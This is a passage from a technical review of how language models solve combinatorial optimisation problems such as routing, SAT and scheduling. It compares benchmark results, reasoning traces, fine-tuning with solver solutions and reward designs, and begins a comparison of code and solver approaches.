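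Shim and Wei compared the system only with versions of itself that lacked checking, repeated attempts or the structured prompts. They did not compare its routes with those from a solver or a simple heuristic, or with the known optimum, so the results don't show how good the routes were. The model also compared the costs of its own routes, and ConstraintBench suggests that such comparisons are unreliable. Without the structured prompts, all five answers they examined by hand broke a constraint. Most of the models they tried struggled to produce valid routes beyond 15 to 20 cities. These models left out cities, repeated them, used the wrong base or ignored the answer format. The checks detected these mistakes, but the models often could not correct them.

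Other systems avoid this problem by having the model write routing code, as in Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), *An Agentic Framework with LLMs for Solving Complex Vehicle Routing Problems*.

### Which errors dominate?

Older models mainly failed by missing or repeating stops, which is almost the only way a readable answer to the plain TSP can be invalid. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot results for ten models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o gave a valid TSP trip on 39 per cent of instances and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 66 per cent. The 2025 models in NLCO averaged over 90 per cent, even on the large instances.

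A simple program can repair this kind of error by deleting the repeats and inserting each missing stop where it adds the least distance. Liu and colleagues do this and also split overloaded routes. Such repairs make a plan valid but not necessarily good. In the five-customer example, splitting the eastern route gives a plan that needs three vans and takes at least 36 blocks, while the best plan needs two vans and takes 34.

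Models break limits more often as constraints are added. Nine of the ten models in that comparison gave valid answers less often on the CVRP than on the TSP, with GPT-4o falling from 39 to 15 per cent. Time windows seem harder to satisfy than load limits. On NLCO's large instances, 85 per cent of answers were feasible with load limits but only 19 per cent with time windows. Missed delivery windows were also the most common routing violation in ConstraintBench, with 29 cases.

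For models that usually satisfy the constraints, the main error is a valid plan that is too long. The three OpenAI models in ConstraintBench gave 60 routing answers, of which 16 were infeasible and 44 were feasible but not optimal. In Liu and colleagues' results, o3-mini gave a valid TSP trip 91 per cent of the time, but its average gap was 306 per cent, not far from what a random order would give on a map of 50 places. Excess length is also harder to detect than other errors, because a program has to compare the plan with a better plan or a lower bound, whereas it can check loads, stops and arrival times from the plan alone.

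## Do models search, or do they recall a rule of thumb?

A model may produce a delivery route that is 10 per cent too long because it compared many routes but stopped too early, or because it followed a simple rule and compared none. The two methods fail on different instances, so knowing which one the model used helps predict when its next answer will be bad. Recent tests suggest that reasoning models compare alternatives on small instances and rely more on rules of thumb as instances grow.

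### Four explanations of a good answer

A model that searches tries out alternatives and keeps the best. A model that follows a known heuristic, such as the nearest neighbour rule, builds one solution step by step. Pattern-matching is looser. For example, the model might list places in an order that runs around the edge of the map, or call a set of conditions impossible because there are so many of them. The model may also have seen the instance and its solution during training.

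| Explanation | Larger instances | New wording | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Optimal answers until there are too many alternatives to compare | Little effect once the model understands the task | Harder when few arrangements are good |
| Known heuristic | Valid answers of gradually falling quality | Little effect once the model recognises the problem | Fails where the heuristic fails |
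| Pattern-matching | Falls off outside the familiar range | Possibly a large effect | Fails when the telltale pattern is gone |
| Memory of the instance | Works at any size, but only on published instances | May fail if new names hide the instance | Fails after a small change to the numbers |

A model can also combine these methods, for example by building a trip with a heuristic and then searching for improvements. The problem-solving tests described below mostly use newly generated instances, so models are unlikely to be recalling particular answers. Memory of the type of problem is harder to rule out, because textbooks have covered most of these problems for decades.

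### From listing every trip to nearest neighbour

*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator for ten kinds of optimisation problem. Five are linear programs, such as planning how much of each product to make. The other five are the TSP, the knapsack problem, bin packing, job-shop scheduling and network flow, which means shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost along routes of limited capacity. A program creates the numbers, a solver finds the optimum, and a language model rewrites the description as a new story. Each kind of problem has ten instances at each size. An answer counts as correct if its cost or value is within 0.1 per cent of the optimum.

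In the text-only condition, the model had to set up the mathematics and solve it step by step without software. Chen and colleagues print parts of two answers by DeepSeek-V3.2. With four cities, the model worked out that there are three distinct round trips, calculated the length of each and chose the shortest. With eight cities, it proposed to start with the nearest neighbour rule and "then refine it manually". It went from city A to the closest city, D, then to E, and so on. It found that the last leg back to A was long, made some changes to the route and gave a final trip of 502.7 kilometres.

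The change of method makes sense given the limit of 16,128 tokens per response. If writing out and adding up one trip takes about 40 tokens, listing all 2,520 round trips through eight cities would take around 100,000 tokens, while listing the 360 trips through seven cities would just fit. The switch therefore shows only that the model did not try to list every trip when there was no room, not that it is unable to search. Chen and colleagues also found that answer length rose and then fell, as in the NPPC benchmark, and that the fall started shortly before accuracy collapsed.

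### What a calculator and a solver add

Chen and colleagues compared text-only answers with answers produced using code in two ways. In one condition, the model could use Python for calculations but not an optimisation solver. In the other, it wrote a program that passed the problem to the Gurobi solver. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's results on three of the problems, giving the percentage of feasible answers and then the percentage of correct ones.

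| Problem | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | Text only | 73.3 / 58.3 | 70.0 / 10.0 | 64.0 / 2.0 |
| TSP | Text and Python | 86.7 / 85.0 | 72.0 / 70.0 | 52.0 / 44.0 |
| TSP | Solver | 98.3 / 91.7 | 96.0 / 86.0 | 88.0 / 80.0 |
| Knapsack | Text only | 93.9 / 89.2 | 93.2 / 78.0 | 61.8 / 45.6 |
| Knapsack | Text and Python | 98.5 / 87.7 | 98.3 / 83.3 | 87.1 / 78.6 |
| Knapsack | Solver | 100.0 / 92.3 | 100.0 / 91.7 | 100.0 / 95.7 |
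| Network flow | Text only | 40.0 / 10.0 | 15.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Network flow | Text and Python | 90.0 / 90.0 | 85.0 / 85.0 | 75.0 / 75.0 |
| Network flow | Solver | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

The text-only results on the TSP look like those of a heuristic. As the instances grew, the share of valid trips fell only slightly, while the share of optimal trips fell from 58 to 2 per cent. The average gap rose from 1.1 per cent on easy instances to 10.1 and 11.7 per cent on medium and hard ones. The last two gaps are similar to those of the nearest neighbour rule on the OPRO paper's maps of 10 to 20 cities, though the maps are different. A heuristic does not explain the invalid answers, which were about a third of the total. Nearest neighbour always gives a valid trip if the model follows it correctly, so these answers must have another cause, such as forgotten cities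 or unfinished working.

A model reasoning only in text can fail at a problem that is not NP-hard, such as network flow. Fast exact algorithms exist for it, yet the model solved only 10 per cent of the easy instances and none of the others. Every shipment has to fit the supplies, the demands and the route limits at once, and finding the cheapest combination takes many exact calculations.

Python helped a great deal. On the TSP, the valid trips found this way were almost always optimal, with an average gap below 0.5 per cent, but on hard instances barely half the answers were valid. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model could handle separate calculations but lost track of the overall plan. A program that tries every trip and runs out of time would produce the same pattern, so the cause may be simpler. On network flow, the model could use SciPy, a scientific library with a linear programming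 routine that solves such problems exactly, so the comparison with a solver is also less clear than it seems.

When a model uses a solver, the remaining errors must come from translating the problem into code or running that code. To find out what makes translation fail, Chen and colleagues changed the problems in three ways. Accuracy changed little when they used more technical wording or added a fixed amount to every solution, such as an extra 10 kilometres on every possible route. Adding constraints lowered accuracy substantially, with or without a solver. On the TSP, for example, they banned the road between two cities and required the trip to use exactly one of two other roads.

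They take this as a sign that models depend on familiar textbook versions of problems. That is a reasonable explanation for the solver results, because Gurobi can easily handle one more constraint if the program states it correctly. The text-only results are harder to interpret, because a banned road also breaks the nearest neighbour rule. The rule may choose that road or lead to a place with no other way on, so a model that understood the constraint perfectly could still get a worse answer.

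### The same problem in different clothes

More technical wording disguises the problem only slightly, because it is still obviously about a round trip. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, changed the setting as well. They took random instances of the knapsack problem, the TSP and graph colouring, where the goal is to use as few colours as possible while giving linked points different colours. They wrote each instance in textbook form and in three everyday versions. For example, graph colouring became a plan for birthday parties at which no guest meets an ex, and the TSP became a seating plan for a round table of diplomats, with political tension in place of distance.

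They also inverted the rules. The inverted TSP asks for the longest trip, but changes the distances so that the same trip is still the best. In the four-town road example from the start of this report, the largest distance is 8. If every distance d becomes 9 − d, the trips of length 16, 16 and 18 become trips of length 20, 20 and 18, so the first two are now the longest. A model that compared all the trips would find this version as easy as the original.

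The random set had 150 instances of each problem, with 4 to 9 cities or points, or 4 to 24 knapsack items. The table shows the percentage solved optimally. GPT-4o received one worked example, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, received none. The everyday figures are averages over three versions. The last column is for a simple greedy rule (nearest neighbour for the TSP) applied to the original instance.

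| Problem | Model | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o | 60 | 55 | 1 | 98 |
| Graph colouring | DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 97 | 38 | 98 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 50 | 48 | 45 | 75 |
| Knapsack | DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 62 | 67 | 75 |
| TSP | GPT-4o | 37 | 28 | 28 | 31 |
| TSP | DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 23 | 28 | 31 |

Presenting the problems as everyday stories lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points. Inverting the rules of graph colouring lowered it far more, leaving almost no correct answers. Across all three problems, only about 10 per cent of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted instances would have been right under the original rules, which suggests that most errors did not come from overlooking a word such as "non-adjacent" and solving the usual problem. Telling the model which textbook problem its task resembled usually did not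 restore its accuracy.

When GPT-4o wrote a program for Gurobi instead, it solved 86 per cent of textbook TSP instances but only 49 per cent of the everyday ones. Gurobi did the searching in both cases, so the drop came from errors in interpreting or coding the problem. A drop in accuracy after a change of wording is therefore weak evidence about how a model searches.

DeepSeek-R1 failed differently. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 traces in which it had answered directly and missed the optimum, and in 93 it had reached its token limit before settling on a solution. It tended to generate as many candidate solutions as it could and check each step several times, which is an inefficient form of search. R1 may have scored low on inverted colouring because the unfamiliar rules made each check take longer. Duchnowski and colleagues see the large swings between versions as evidence against a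 robust reasoning mechanism. The swings do suggest that R1 is unreliable, but they don't show that it was recalling a rule of thumb.

### Instances on which the greedy rule fails

Duchnowski and colleagues made a second set using only instances that the greedy rules do not solve optimally, so a model that only followed those rules would score zero. On problems stated in textbook form, GPT-4o's score fell from 60 to 25 per cent on graph colouring, from 50 to 15 on the knapsack problem and from 37 to 21 on the TSP. It seems to have relied partly on greedy rules, or on another method that fails on the same instances.

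R1 fell from 63 to 49 per cent on the knapsack problem, but only from 100 to 98 on graph colouring and from 35 to 32 on the TSP. The greedy rules can't easily explain the results on graph colouring and the TSP. The sets are not perfectly matched, since the harder colouring instances all have at least six points, but that should have made them more difficult for R1.

Models can also take shortcuts when they write code. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for efficiency sometimes led models to replace a complete search with an approximation.

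### Where search is hardest

3SAT, a problem with true-or-false variables that NPPC also used, gives finer control over difficulty. Ten variables have 1,024 possible settings, and each random three-part condition rules out one-eighth of them. On average, about 71 settings are left after 20 conditions and about three after 43. After 110 conditions, there are almost certainly none.

Large random instances change suddenly from nearly always solvable to nearly always unsolvable at about 4.27 conditions per variable, a point researchers call the phase transition. Far below that ratio, almost any sensible choices lead to a solution, while far above it, contradictions turn up quickly. Solvers take longest near the transition because solutions are rare and a wrong choice may not lead to a contradiction until many more variables have values. The number of conditions is also a poor predictor of whether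 an instance in this region is solvable, which makes the region a good place to tell search from pattern-matching.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 5,000 formulas with up to ten variables. Some prompts gave the formula, and others turned it into a menu that had to satisfy every guest's likes and dislikes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did well on easy formulas, but accuracy dropped to about 10 per cent in the hard region. All four ran as ordinary chat models and are now old.

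DeepSeek-R1 did better in the hard region than the other models did in the easy ones. The other models succeeded more often when a larger share of all settings worked, as one would expect if they were guessing, but R1's accuracy hardly depended on that share. R1 also wrote more in the hard region, much as a search program would take more steps there.

R1's working contained recognisable search. The model gave a variable a value, followed the consequences, and went back to an earlier choice when it met a contradiction. It also used tricks such as starting with the variables that appear most often. These are all textbook techniques, so here the model recalled a search method and used it. GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back.

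R1's search was unreliable, however. In one trace it checked only 47 of 48 conditions. In another it went back to an earlier choice but kept using a value it should have erased. It also stopped before trying every branch and declared that a solvable formula had no solution. Its search was less orderly when the formula appeared as a menu. Hazra and colleagues base this account on a close reading of selected traces, so it is better evidence of what R1 can do than of how often R1 does it.

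### Pairs of almost identical formulas

A model can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about solvability without working out the answer. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models on formulas with 75 variables and found that most called nearly every formula solvable. Their accuracy was close to 100 per cent on formulas with few conditions and close to zero on those with many.

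The researchers therefore paired unsolvable formulas with solvable ones, which they made by changing or deleting one condition. A model scored a point only if it judged both formulas correctly. Random guessing gives 25 per cent, and always answering "solvable" gives zero. The two formulas have almost the same length and contents, so surface patterns are of little use in telling them apart.

GPT-5 got 79 per cent of pairs right with 25 variables. Most models without special training for reasoning scored below 20 per cent at that size, worse than guessing, because they tended to answer "solvable". With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35 per cent, but that figure covers only the fifth or so of its runs that finished before the time limit. GPT-5 still did very well with 50 variables on 2SAT, where each condition has two parts and a fast exact method exists, so size alone does not explain the 35 per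 cent score.

Zhang and colleagues also converted the formulas into instances of vertex cover, the NPPC task of choosing points in a graph. The answers should be the same, but GPT-5's score at 25 variables fell from 79 to about 27 per cent. The drop suggests a strong dependence on presentation, but the new version is also much longer, because the standard conversion turns 25 variables and 90 conditions into a graph with 320 points. Across all the models, the answers to the two versions agreed 75 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that the models solved the problems, since a model that always answered "yes" would reach 100 per cent.

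### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that reasoning models fail once problems get large enough. The researchers compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles whose size they could increase, which involved moving disks, jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying a group across a river. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets models handle larger puzzles before they fail but doesn't remove the basic limitation.

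A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), disputes that conclusion. Its human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection is that the required output is very long. Moving a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens. A simple known procedure gives each move, so a long solution does not mean a hard problem. A model that could state the procedure correctly would still fail if it had to write out every move.

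The other main objection is that some puzzles had no solution, so models were marked wrong whatever they answered. The classic river crossing with a three-person boat cannot be solved for six or more pairs of travellers. Any collapse measured on such instances is not evidence about reasoning. The *Comment* recommends checking that puzzles are solvable and accepting other forms of solution, such as a program that generates the moves.

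These objections defeat the claim of a fundamental limit, at least as far as it rests on those puzzles. They don't fully explain why performance declines with problem size, because it also declines in tests with short answers and solutions known to exist. DeepSeek-R1's performance fell steeply on NPPC's larger 3SAT instances, where the answer is a list of true-or-false values. The text-only TSP results in OPT-Engine also fell steeply, even though a route through 20 cities fits on one line.

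Token limits still restrict how much working a model can write out, as R1's unfinished attempts in the knapsack study show. A higher limit would let a model solve somewhat larger instances. But the gain is small if the model lists alternatives, because going from eight cities to nine multiplies the number of round trips by eight. To solve much larger instances, the model needs a better search method or has to accept a good answer that may not be the best.

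DeepSeek-V3.2 did clearly better with reasoning on NLCO, even on the small instances. The finding that ordinary models match reasoning models on the easiest problems therefore does not apply well to combinatorial optimisation.

### Reading the model's internal activations

All these studies judge a model only by what it writes. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) also examines activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. It covers three Llama models and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, with 3 to 120 billion weights, and uses 1,341 instances from published collections for bin packing, graph colouring, job-shop scheduling and the knapsack problem.

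First they asked the models direct questions about each instance. The models reliably gave facts stated in the text, such as the number of points in a graph. They did much worse when the answer required a count or comparison, and worst on averages and similar calculations. On the hardest questions, the gpt-oss models often declined to give a number, while the Llama models usually gave a wrong one.

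Then the researchers gave the language model each instance without a question and recorded the activations in its last layer. They trained small statistical models, called probes, to predict the same facts from those activations. The probes sometimes recovered facts that the language model got wrong when asked, especially harder ones. In other cases the language model's direct answers were better.

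A successful probe does not prove that the language model computed the fact. Da Ros and colleagues point out that a probe may exploit correlations among the instances. The way they combined the activations could also contribute to the probe's success. If the activations carry information about each item's weight, averaging them over the whole text may reveal the average weight even if the model never calculated it.

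The practical test was to predict which of several existing algorithms would do best on a given instance. Predictions from the activations were about as accurate as predictions from features designed by experts. The only significant difference was on bin packing, where the activations gave predictions that were about 4 percentage points more accurate. But the task left little room for large differences in accuracy, since the best type of classifier, averaged over the experiments, beat always choosing the most frequent winner by only about 4 points.

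The size of the language model made no significant difference to these predictions, even though larger models answered the direct questions better. This suggests that the predictions relied on fairly basic features of the instance, such as its size or the spread of its numbers. These features could help a model match an instance to a familiar type. The experiment recorded activations while the models read the instances, not while they solved them, so it does not show whether they compare alternatives internally before writing an answer.

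## Does training on such problems close the gap?

Apart from the GPT-3.5 that Masoud and colleagues fine-tuned on 400 trips, the models discussed so far had no known special training on the problems they faced. Training on many solved instances gives much better solutions, but this doesn't show that a general model can work out a good solution to a problem it has only just read about, as zero-shot or few-shot success would. It shows that someone with a large supply of solved instances can turn a language model into a solver for that problem. Producing those instances usually requires a good solver already.

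Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to write a solution directly after the problem, with no working in between. Their method has five steps:

1. A program generates instances and writes each one out as text. For the TSP, the text lists the coordinates of every place and, as a hint, its two nearest neighbours with their distances.
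2. A specialised solver finds an optimal or near-optimal solution. For the TSP and the CVRP, this is LKH-3, a version of Helsgaun's program.
3. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the solver's answer token by token, from 500,000 solved instances of each problem.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each of up to 3,200 further instances. A program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the average of their group more likely.
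5. At test time, the model again writes eight answers, with some randomness, and a program keeps the best feasible one.

The seven problems are the TSP, the CVRP, orienteering, minimum vertex cover, maximum independent set (the largest group of points with no links between them), job-shop scheduling and flow-shop scheduling (where all jobs pass through the machines in the same order). Instances have 10 to 100 places or points, or 5 to 20 jobs and machines. The main results come from a separate model for each problem.

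The hints about near neighbours mattered little. When the researchers trained without them, the average gap rose from 1.07 to 1.17 per cent on the TSP and from 1.85 to 2.47 per cent on orienteering.

### The reward

After supervised training alone, the model often broke limits by a small amount. Its infeasible orienteering routes were on average 2.8 per cent too long, and its infeasible delivery plans exceeded the load limit by about 5 per cent. The solver's answers show what good solutions look like, but copying them doesn't teach the model that a van with one parcel too many is useless. The reinforcement learning stage therefore scores feasibility as well as quality:

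reward = (w₀z + w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ) + α / (1 + gap)

Here z is 1 if a program can read the answer, and each c is 1 if the answer satisfies one constraint. An unreadable answer scores zero. The weights w add up to 1, and α, which sets the importance of quality, is also 1. For the TSP, a readable format has a weight of 0.2, visiting every place exactly once 0.5, and returning to the start 0.3. An optimal trip scores 2, and a valid trip with a gap of 10 per cent scores about 1.91. When the goal is to maximise something, such as the prizes in orienteering, the last term is instead the value found divided by the best value.

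Taken literally, the formula would reward leaving out towns. On the four-town road, the trip 0 → 1 → −2 → 0 skips the farthest town and has length 6, so its "gap" is −62.5 per cent. Its reward is 0.5 + 2.67 = 3.17, compared with 2 for an optimal trip. Elsewhere the paper gives infeasible answers a quality reward of zero, and the training program presumably does too.

### What each stage adds

The table gives the percentage of feasible answers, then the average gap in per cent.

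| Problem | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Supervised training | With reinforcement learning | With best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 39 / 33.8 | 48 / 71.0 | 89 / 2.3 | 91 / 2.3 | 100 / 1.07 |
| Orienteering | 59 / 55.2 | 60 / 40.5 | 54 / 2.3 | 92 / 4.3 | 100 / 1.85 |
| CVRP | 15 / 76.6 | 26 / 30.5 | 59 / 6.0 | 80 / 8.3 | 100 / 4.53 |
| Independent set | 8 / 11.7 | 41 / 1.6 | 80 / 1.7 | 83 / 1.3 | 94 / 1.04 |
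| Vertex cover | 6 / 16.7 | 38 / 4.2 | 98 / 2.4 | 98 / 2.4 | 100 / 1.29 |
| Flow shop | 88 / 20.6 | 100 / 16.7 | 100 / 2.2 | 100 / 2.1 | 100 / 1.03 |
| Job shop | 7 / 97.9 | 5 / 26.3 | 100 / 11.0 | 100 / 10.9 | 100 / 8.20 |

The final gaps of 1.03 to 8.20 per cent are far below those of the general models. The gaps cover only feasible answers, so DeepSeek-R1's 1.6 per cent on independent set excludes the 59 per cent of instances on which it gave no valid answer.

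Nearly all the solution quality comes from learning to imitate the solver. Reinforcement learning mainly made more answers feasible, and the average gap rose on orienteering and the CVRP. Jiang and colleagues attribute the rise to the newly feasible answers now included in the average, since the share of instances solved to within 1, 5 or 10 per cent did not fall noticeably. Choosing the best of eight answers then roughly halved the gap on the three routing problems.

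The comparison with general models is of limited use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are old, and the prompt for every model included an instruction to give the solution "directly", which discourages the working that reasoning models depend on. The prompt also contained a random feasible solution as an example of the format. The delivery-route results that Liu and colleagues report as zero-shot for GPT-4o and o3-mini match these figures exactly, so they probably come from the same runs and are not independent evidence.

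### Heuristics and solvers on the same instances

Simple heuristics are a harder test. The savings heuristic in the next table starts with a separate trip for each customer, then merges trips where that saves the most distance.

| Average gap | 10–30 places | 40–60 | 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, nearest neighbour | 19.4% | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| TSP, farthest insertion with local search | 2.3% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
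| TSP, trained model | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| CVRP, savings heuristic | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| CVRP, trained model | 1.7% | 4.6% | 7.2% |

On the TSP, the trained model clearly beats both heuristics. It does worse than the savings heuristic on the largest CVRP instances, and slightly worse than a greedy rule on the largest vertex cover instances (a gap of 2.35 per cent against 2.21). Its gap grows slowly with instance size, as one would expect from a heuristic. The model doesn't write out its working, so it can't compare alternative trips in text, and it seems to have learned its own rule of thumb that is much better than nearest neighbour.

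Specialised solvers remain ahead. LKH supplies the reference solutions for the TSP, so its gap there is zero by definition, and a genetic algorithm designed for the CVRP found plans 0.19 per cent shorter than LKH-3's. Jiang and colleagues gave Gurobi about 11 seconds per instance, roughly the time their model needs. Gurobi did better than the model on job-shop scheduling (a gap of 2.45 per cent against 8.20), flow-shop scheduling and independent set, but worse on routing, with a gap of 35 per cent on the CVRP. The CVRP result is weak evidence about exact methods, because the researchers used a general formulation with separate variables for every van, so swapping identical vans produces many copies of the same plan.

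The trained model took an average of 11.7 seconds to write eight TSP trips on a server with an NVIDIA H100, a processor built for AI. Concorde needed less than a second on a desktop computer for the walk over 383 mountain peaks. Training the model for job-shop scheduling also took about 65 hours, after solvers had produced half a million solutions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less efficient than lightweight heuristics. They argue that it is more convenient because a user can describe a problem in words without writing a formal model or buying a solver licence. This convenience is limited to problems the model has already been trained on.

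The results are mixed when language models are compared with neural networks designed for optimisation. On published job-shop instances with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the language model's gap was 14.2 per cent, while that of L2D, a network trained for scheduling, was 23.9 per cent. The language model compares less well with routing networks. In Xiu and colleagues' comparison, RouteFinder had CVRP gaps of 1.2 and 1.1 per cent at 50 and 100 customers, against 4.6 and 7.2 per cent for the language model at similar sizes, though the instances and reference solvers differ. *Aligning LLMs with Graph Neural Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) combines the two approaches, using a language model to process the description and a graph network to help represent the instance. It reports gaps of 0.49, 3.09 and 4.39 per cent on three sets of CVRP instances.

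### Adding a picture of the instance

The layout of a map is hard to see from a list of coordinates. In September 2026, Yan, Jiang and colleagues added an image of each instance to the text and trained one model, based on Qwen3-VL, on all seven problems (*VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization*). For routing problems, the image shows each place at its coordinates, with lines to its nearest neighbours. For job-shop scheduling, it shows the operations as a network. The images contain nothing taken from a solution.

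With the best of eight answers, the gap fell from 4.53 to 3.58 per cent on the CVRP and from 8.20 to about 5.85 per cent on job-shop scheduling. It changed little on the other problems. The gap fell most on large instances, from 7.2 to 5.5 per cent on the CVRP and from 16.3 to 10.3 per cent on job-shop scheduling.

It isn't clear that the pictures caused these gains. The text-only results come from the original Qwen2.5 model, which is older, and Yan and colleagues report no run of Qwen3-VL without images. The new system also took 33.8 seconds per instance, compared with 9.8 for the older one. Given more time to generate 64 answers instead of eight, the older model reached 4.3 per cent on the large CVRP instances, better than the new model, and 11.6 per cent on job-shop scheduling, slightly worse than the new model.

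### Recognising that no solution exists

The models above always write a solution, even if none is possible. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to write either a solution or a statement that none exists. They used 10,000 instances each of graph colouring with three colours and minor-embedding, and about half of the instances were unsolvable. Minor-embedding arises in quantum computing, where a program's network of variables has to fit onto a chip with few connections. Each variable gets a connected chain of the chip's quantum bits, no two chains may overlap, and the chains of linked variables must touch.

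At test time, the model answers each instance eight times. If a program confirms any of the solutions, the instance is solvable. Otherwise, the final answer is the majority verdict.

| | Trained model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding: correct verdicts | 99.9% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Embedding: valid solution when one exists | 23.4% | 8.6% | 31.2% |
| Colouring: correct verdicts | 89.2% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
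| Colouring: valid solution when one exists | 6.8% | 4.4% | 24.3% |

GPT-5.2 labelled almost every colouring instance unsolvable, so its accuracy was no better than chance. The trained model classified instances far more accurately, but it could seldom produce a solution for those it labelled solvable, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning produced solutions more often. The trained model has probably learned features that correlate with solvability, such as how densely the points are linked. Its accuracy on unsolvable embeddings fell from 99.8 to 75.6 per cent on instances unlike the training data, which fits this explanation. Pairs of almost identical graphs, like the pairs of formulas used with GPT-5, would be a stricter test.

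A user can check a solution but not a bare statement that none exists. An exact solver can prove that there is no solution. The failed solutions were still somewhat useful as starting points for a local search program. On solvable colouring instances, the program succeeded within 30 seconds 98.6 per cent of the time when it started from the trained model's answers, compared with 95.0 per cent when it started from random ones.

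### Does the skill carry over?

Jiang and colleagues' "large" instances lie within the range of sizes the model trained on, so their results don't show what happens beyond 100 places. Their test of other map layouts was also mild, because the training maps already included some with two or three clusters. On TSP maps with seven clusters, the gap rose from 1.07 to 1.41 per cent. On five TSPLIB maps with 51 to 76 places, the average gap was about 2.7 per cent, at least twice that on random maps of similar size. The gaps on these five maps ranged from zero to 4.5 per cent, with the largest on berlin52.

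Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NP-Engine*, trained the same 7-billion-weight model family on ten problems by reinforcement learning, without solver solutions to copy. They then tested it on slightly larger instances than it was trained on. The training maps had up to 45 cities, and the test maps had 45 to 55. Quality is the ratio of the model's result to that of a heuristic. An equally good result scores 100 per cent, and an infeasible one scores zero.

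| | All ten problems: feasible | Quality | Round trips: feasible | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.6% | 14.6% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| After training | 93.1% | 46.6% | 98.2% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI's o3, no such training | 91.5% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 65.1% |

The trained model nearly always gave a valid round trip, but rarely a good one. This category combines the TSP with a search for the longest round trip in a graph. If the quality was similar on both, the TSP trips were about 3.4 times as long as the heuristic's. For comparison, visiting 50 places in a random order gives a trip about 4.6 times as long as the shortest one. The reward may be partly responsible. An infeasible answer scored −1.5 and a feasible one between 0 and 1, so the model gained more from making an invalid answer valid than it could from improving a valid one. The difference from Jiang and colleagues' results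 also suggests how much their model's performance depended on the solver solutions.

In a follow-up paper, *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that the training also raised scores on other tasks, by 2.2 points in mathematics, 1.2 in logic, 4.1 in knowledge questions and 6.1 in following instructions. They suggest that the model learned a general habit of proposing and refining candidate solutions. However, the largest gain was in following instructions, which fits the simpler explanation that the model got better at obeying stated rules.

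None of these subjects is a new optimisation problem. Jiang and colleagues trained a single model on all seven of their problems, and its gaps (0.86 per cent on the TSP and 4.50 per cent on the CVRP) were close to those of the separate models, but they tested it on the same seven. The system that combines a language model with a graph network needed further training for each of the two new problem types its developers tried, including vehicle routing with pickups as well as deliveries.

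## What changes when the model may write code or call a solver?

A model trained to write routes needs more training for each new type of problem. A model that writes code can start on a new problem at once, because the program does the searching. How much is left for the model to do varies:

| Variant | What the model contributes | What the computer contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Translating for a solver | Variables, constraints and objective | The whole search, and a proof of optimality if time allows |
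| Writing a heuristic | The constraints and the search method | Running the method |
| Evolving heuristics | Many versions of a program | Running and scoring each version, keeping the best |
| Steering a solver | The choice of which part of a solution to rework | Solving that part again |

### Stating the problem for a solver

To translate the problem of the town with five customers and two vans, the model defines variables for which van serves each customer and for the order of the stops. It adds the rules that both vans go out and that each carries at most ten parcels, and it sets the objective of minimising the total distance. The solver then finds the 34-block plan by itself, so the model doesn't have to notice that C and D should change places.

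If the model leaves out the load limit, the solver returns the 30-block plan, which puts 12 parcels in one van. The solver gives no error message because that plan is optimal for the problem without the limit.

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang and colleagues compared having a model translate a problem for a solver with having it write its own search program. They tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 problems, of which 58 need any valid solution and 42 need the best one. Each model tackled every problem in three ways. In the first, it wrote a complete search in plain Python. In the second, it stated the constraints in Python for CP-SAT, a solver in Google's OR-Tools. In the third, it stated them in MiniZinc, a language for describing such problems, and CP-SAT again did the search.

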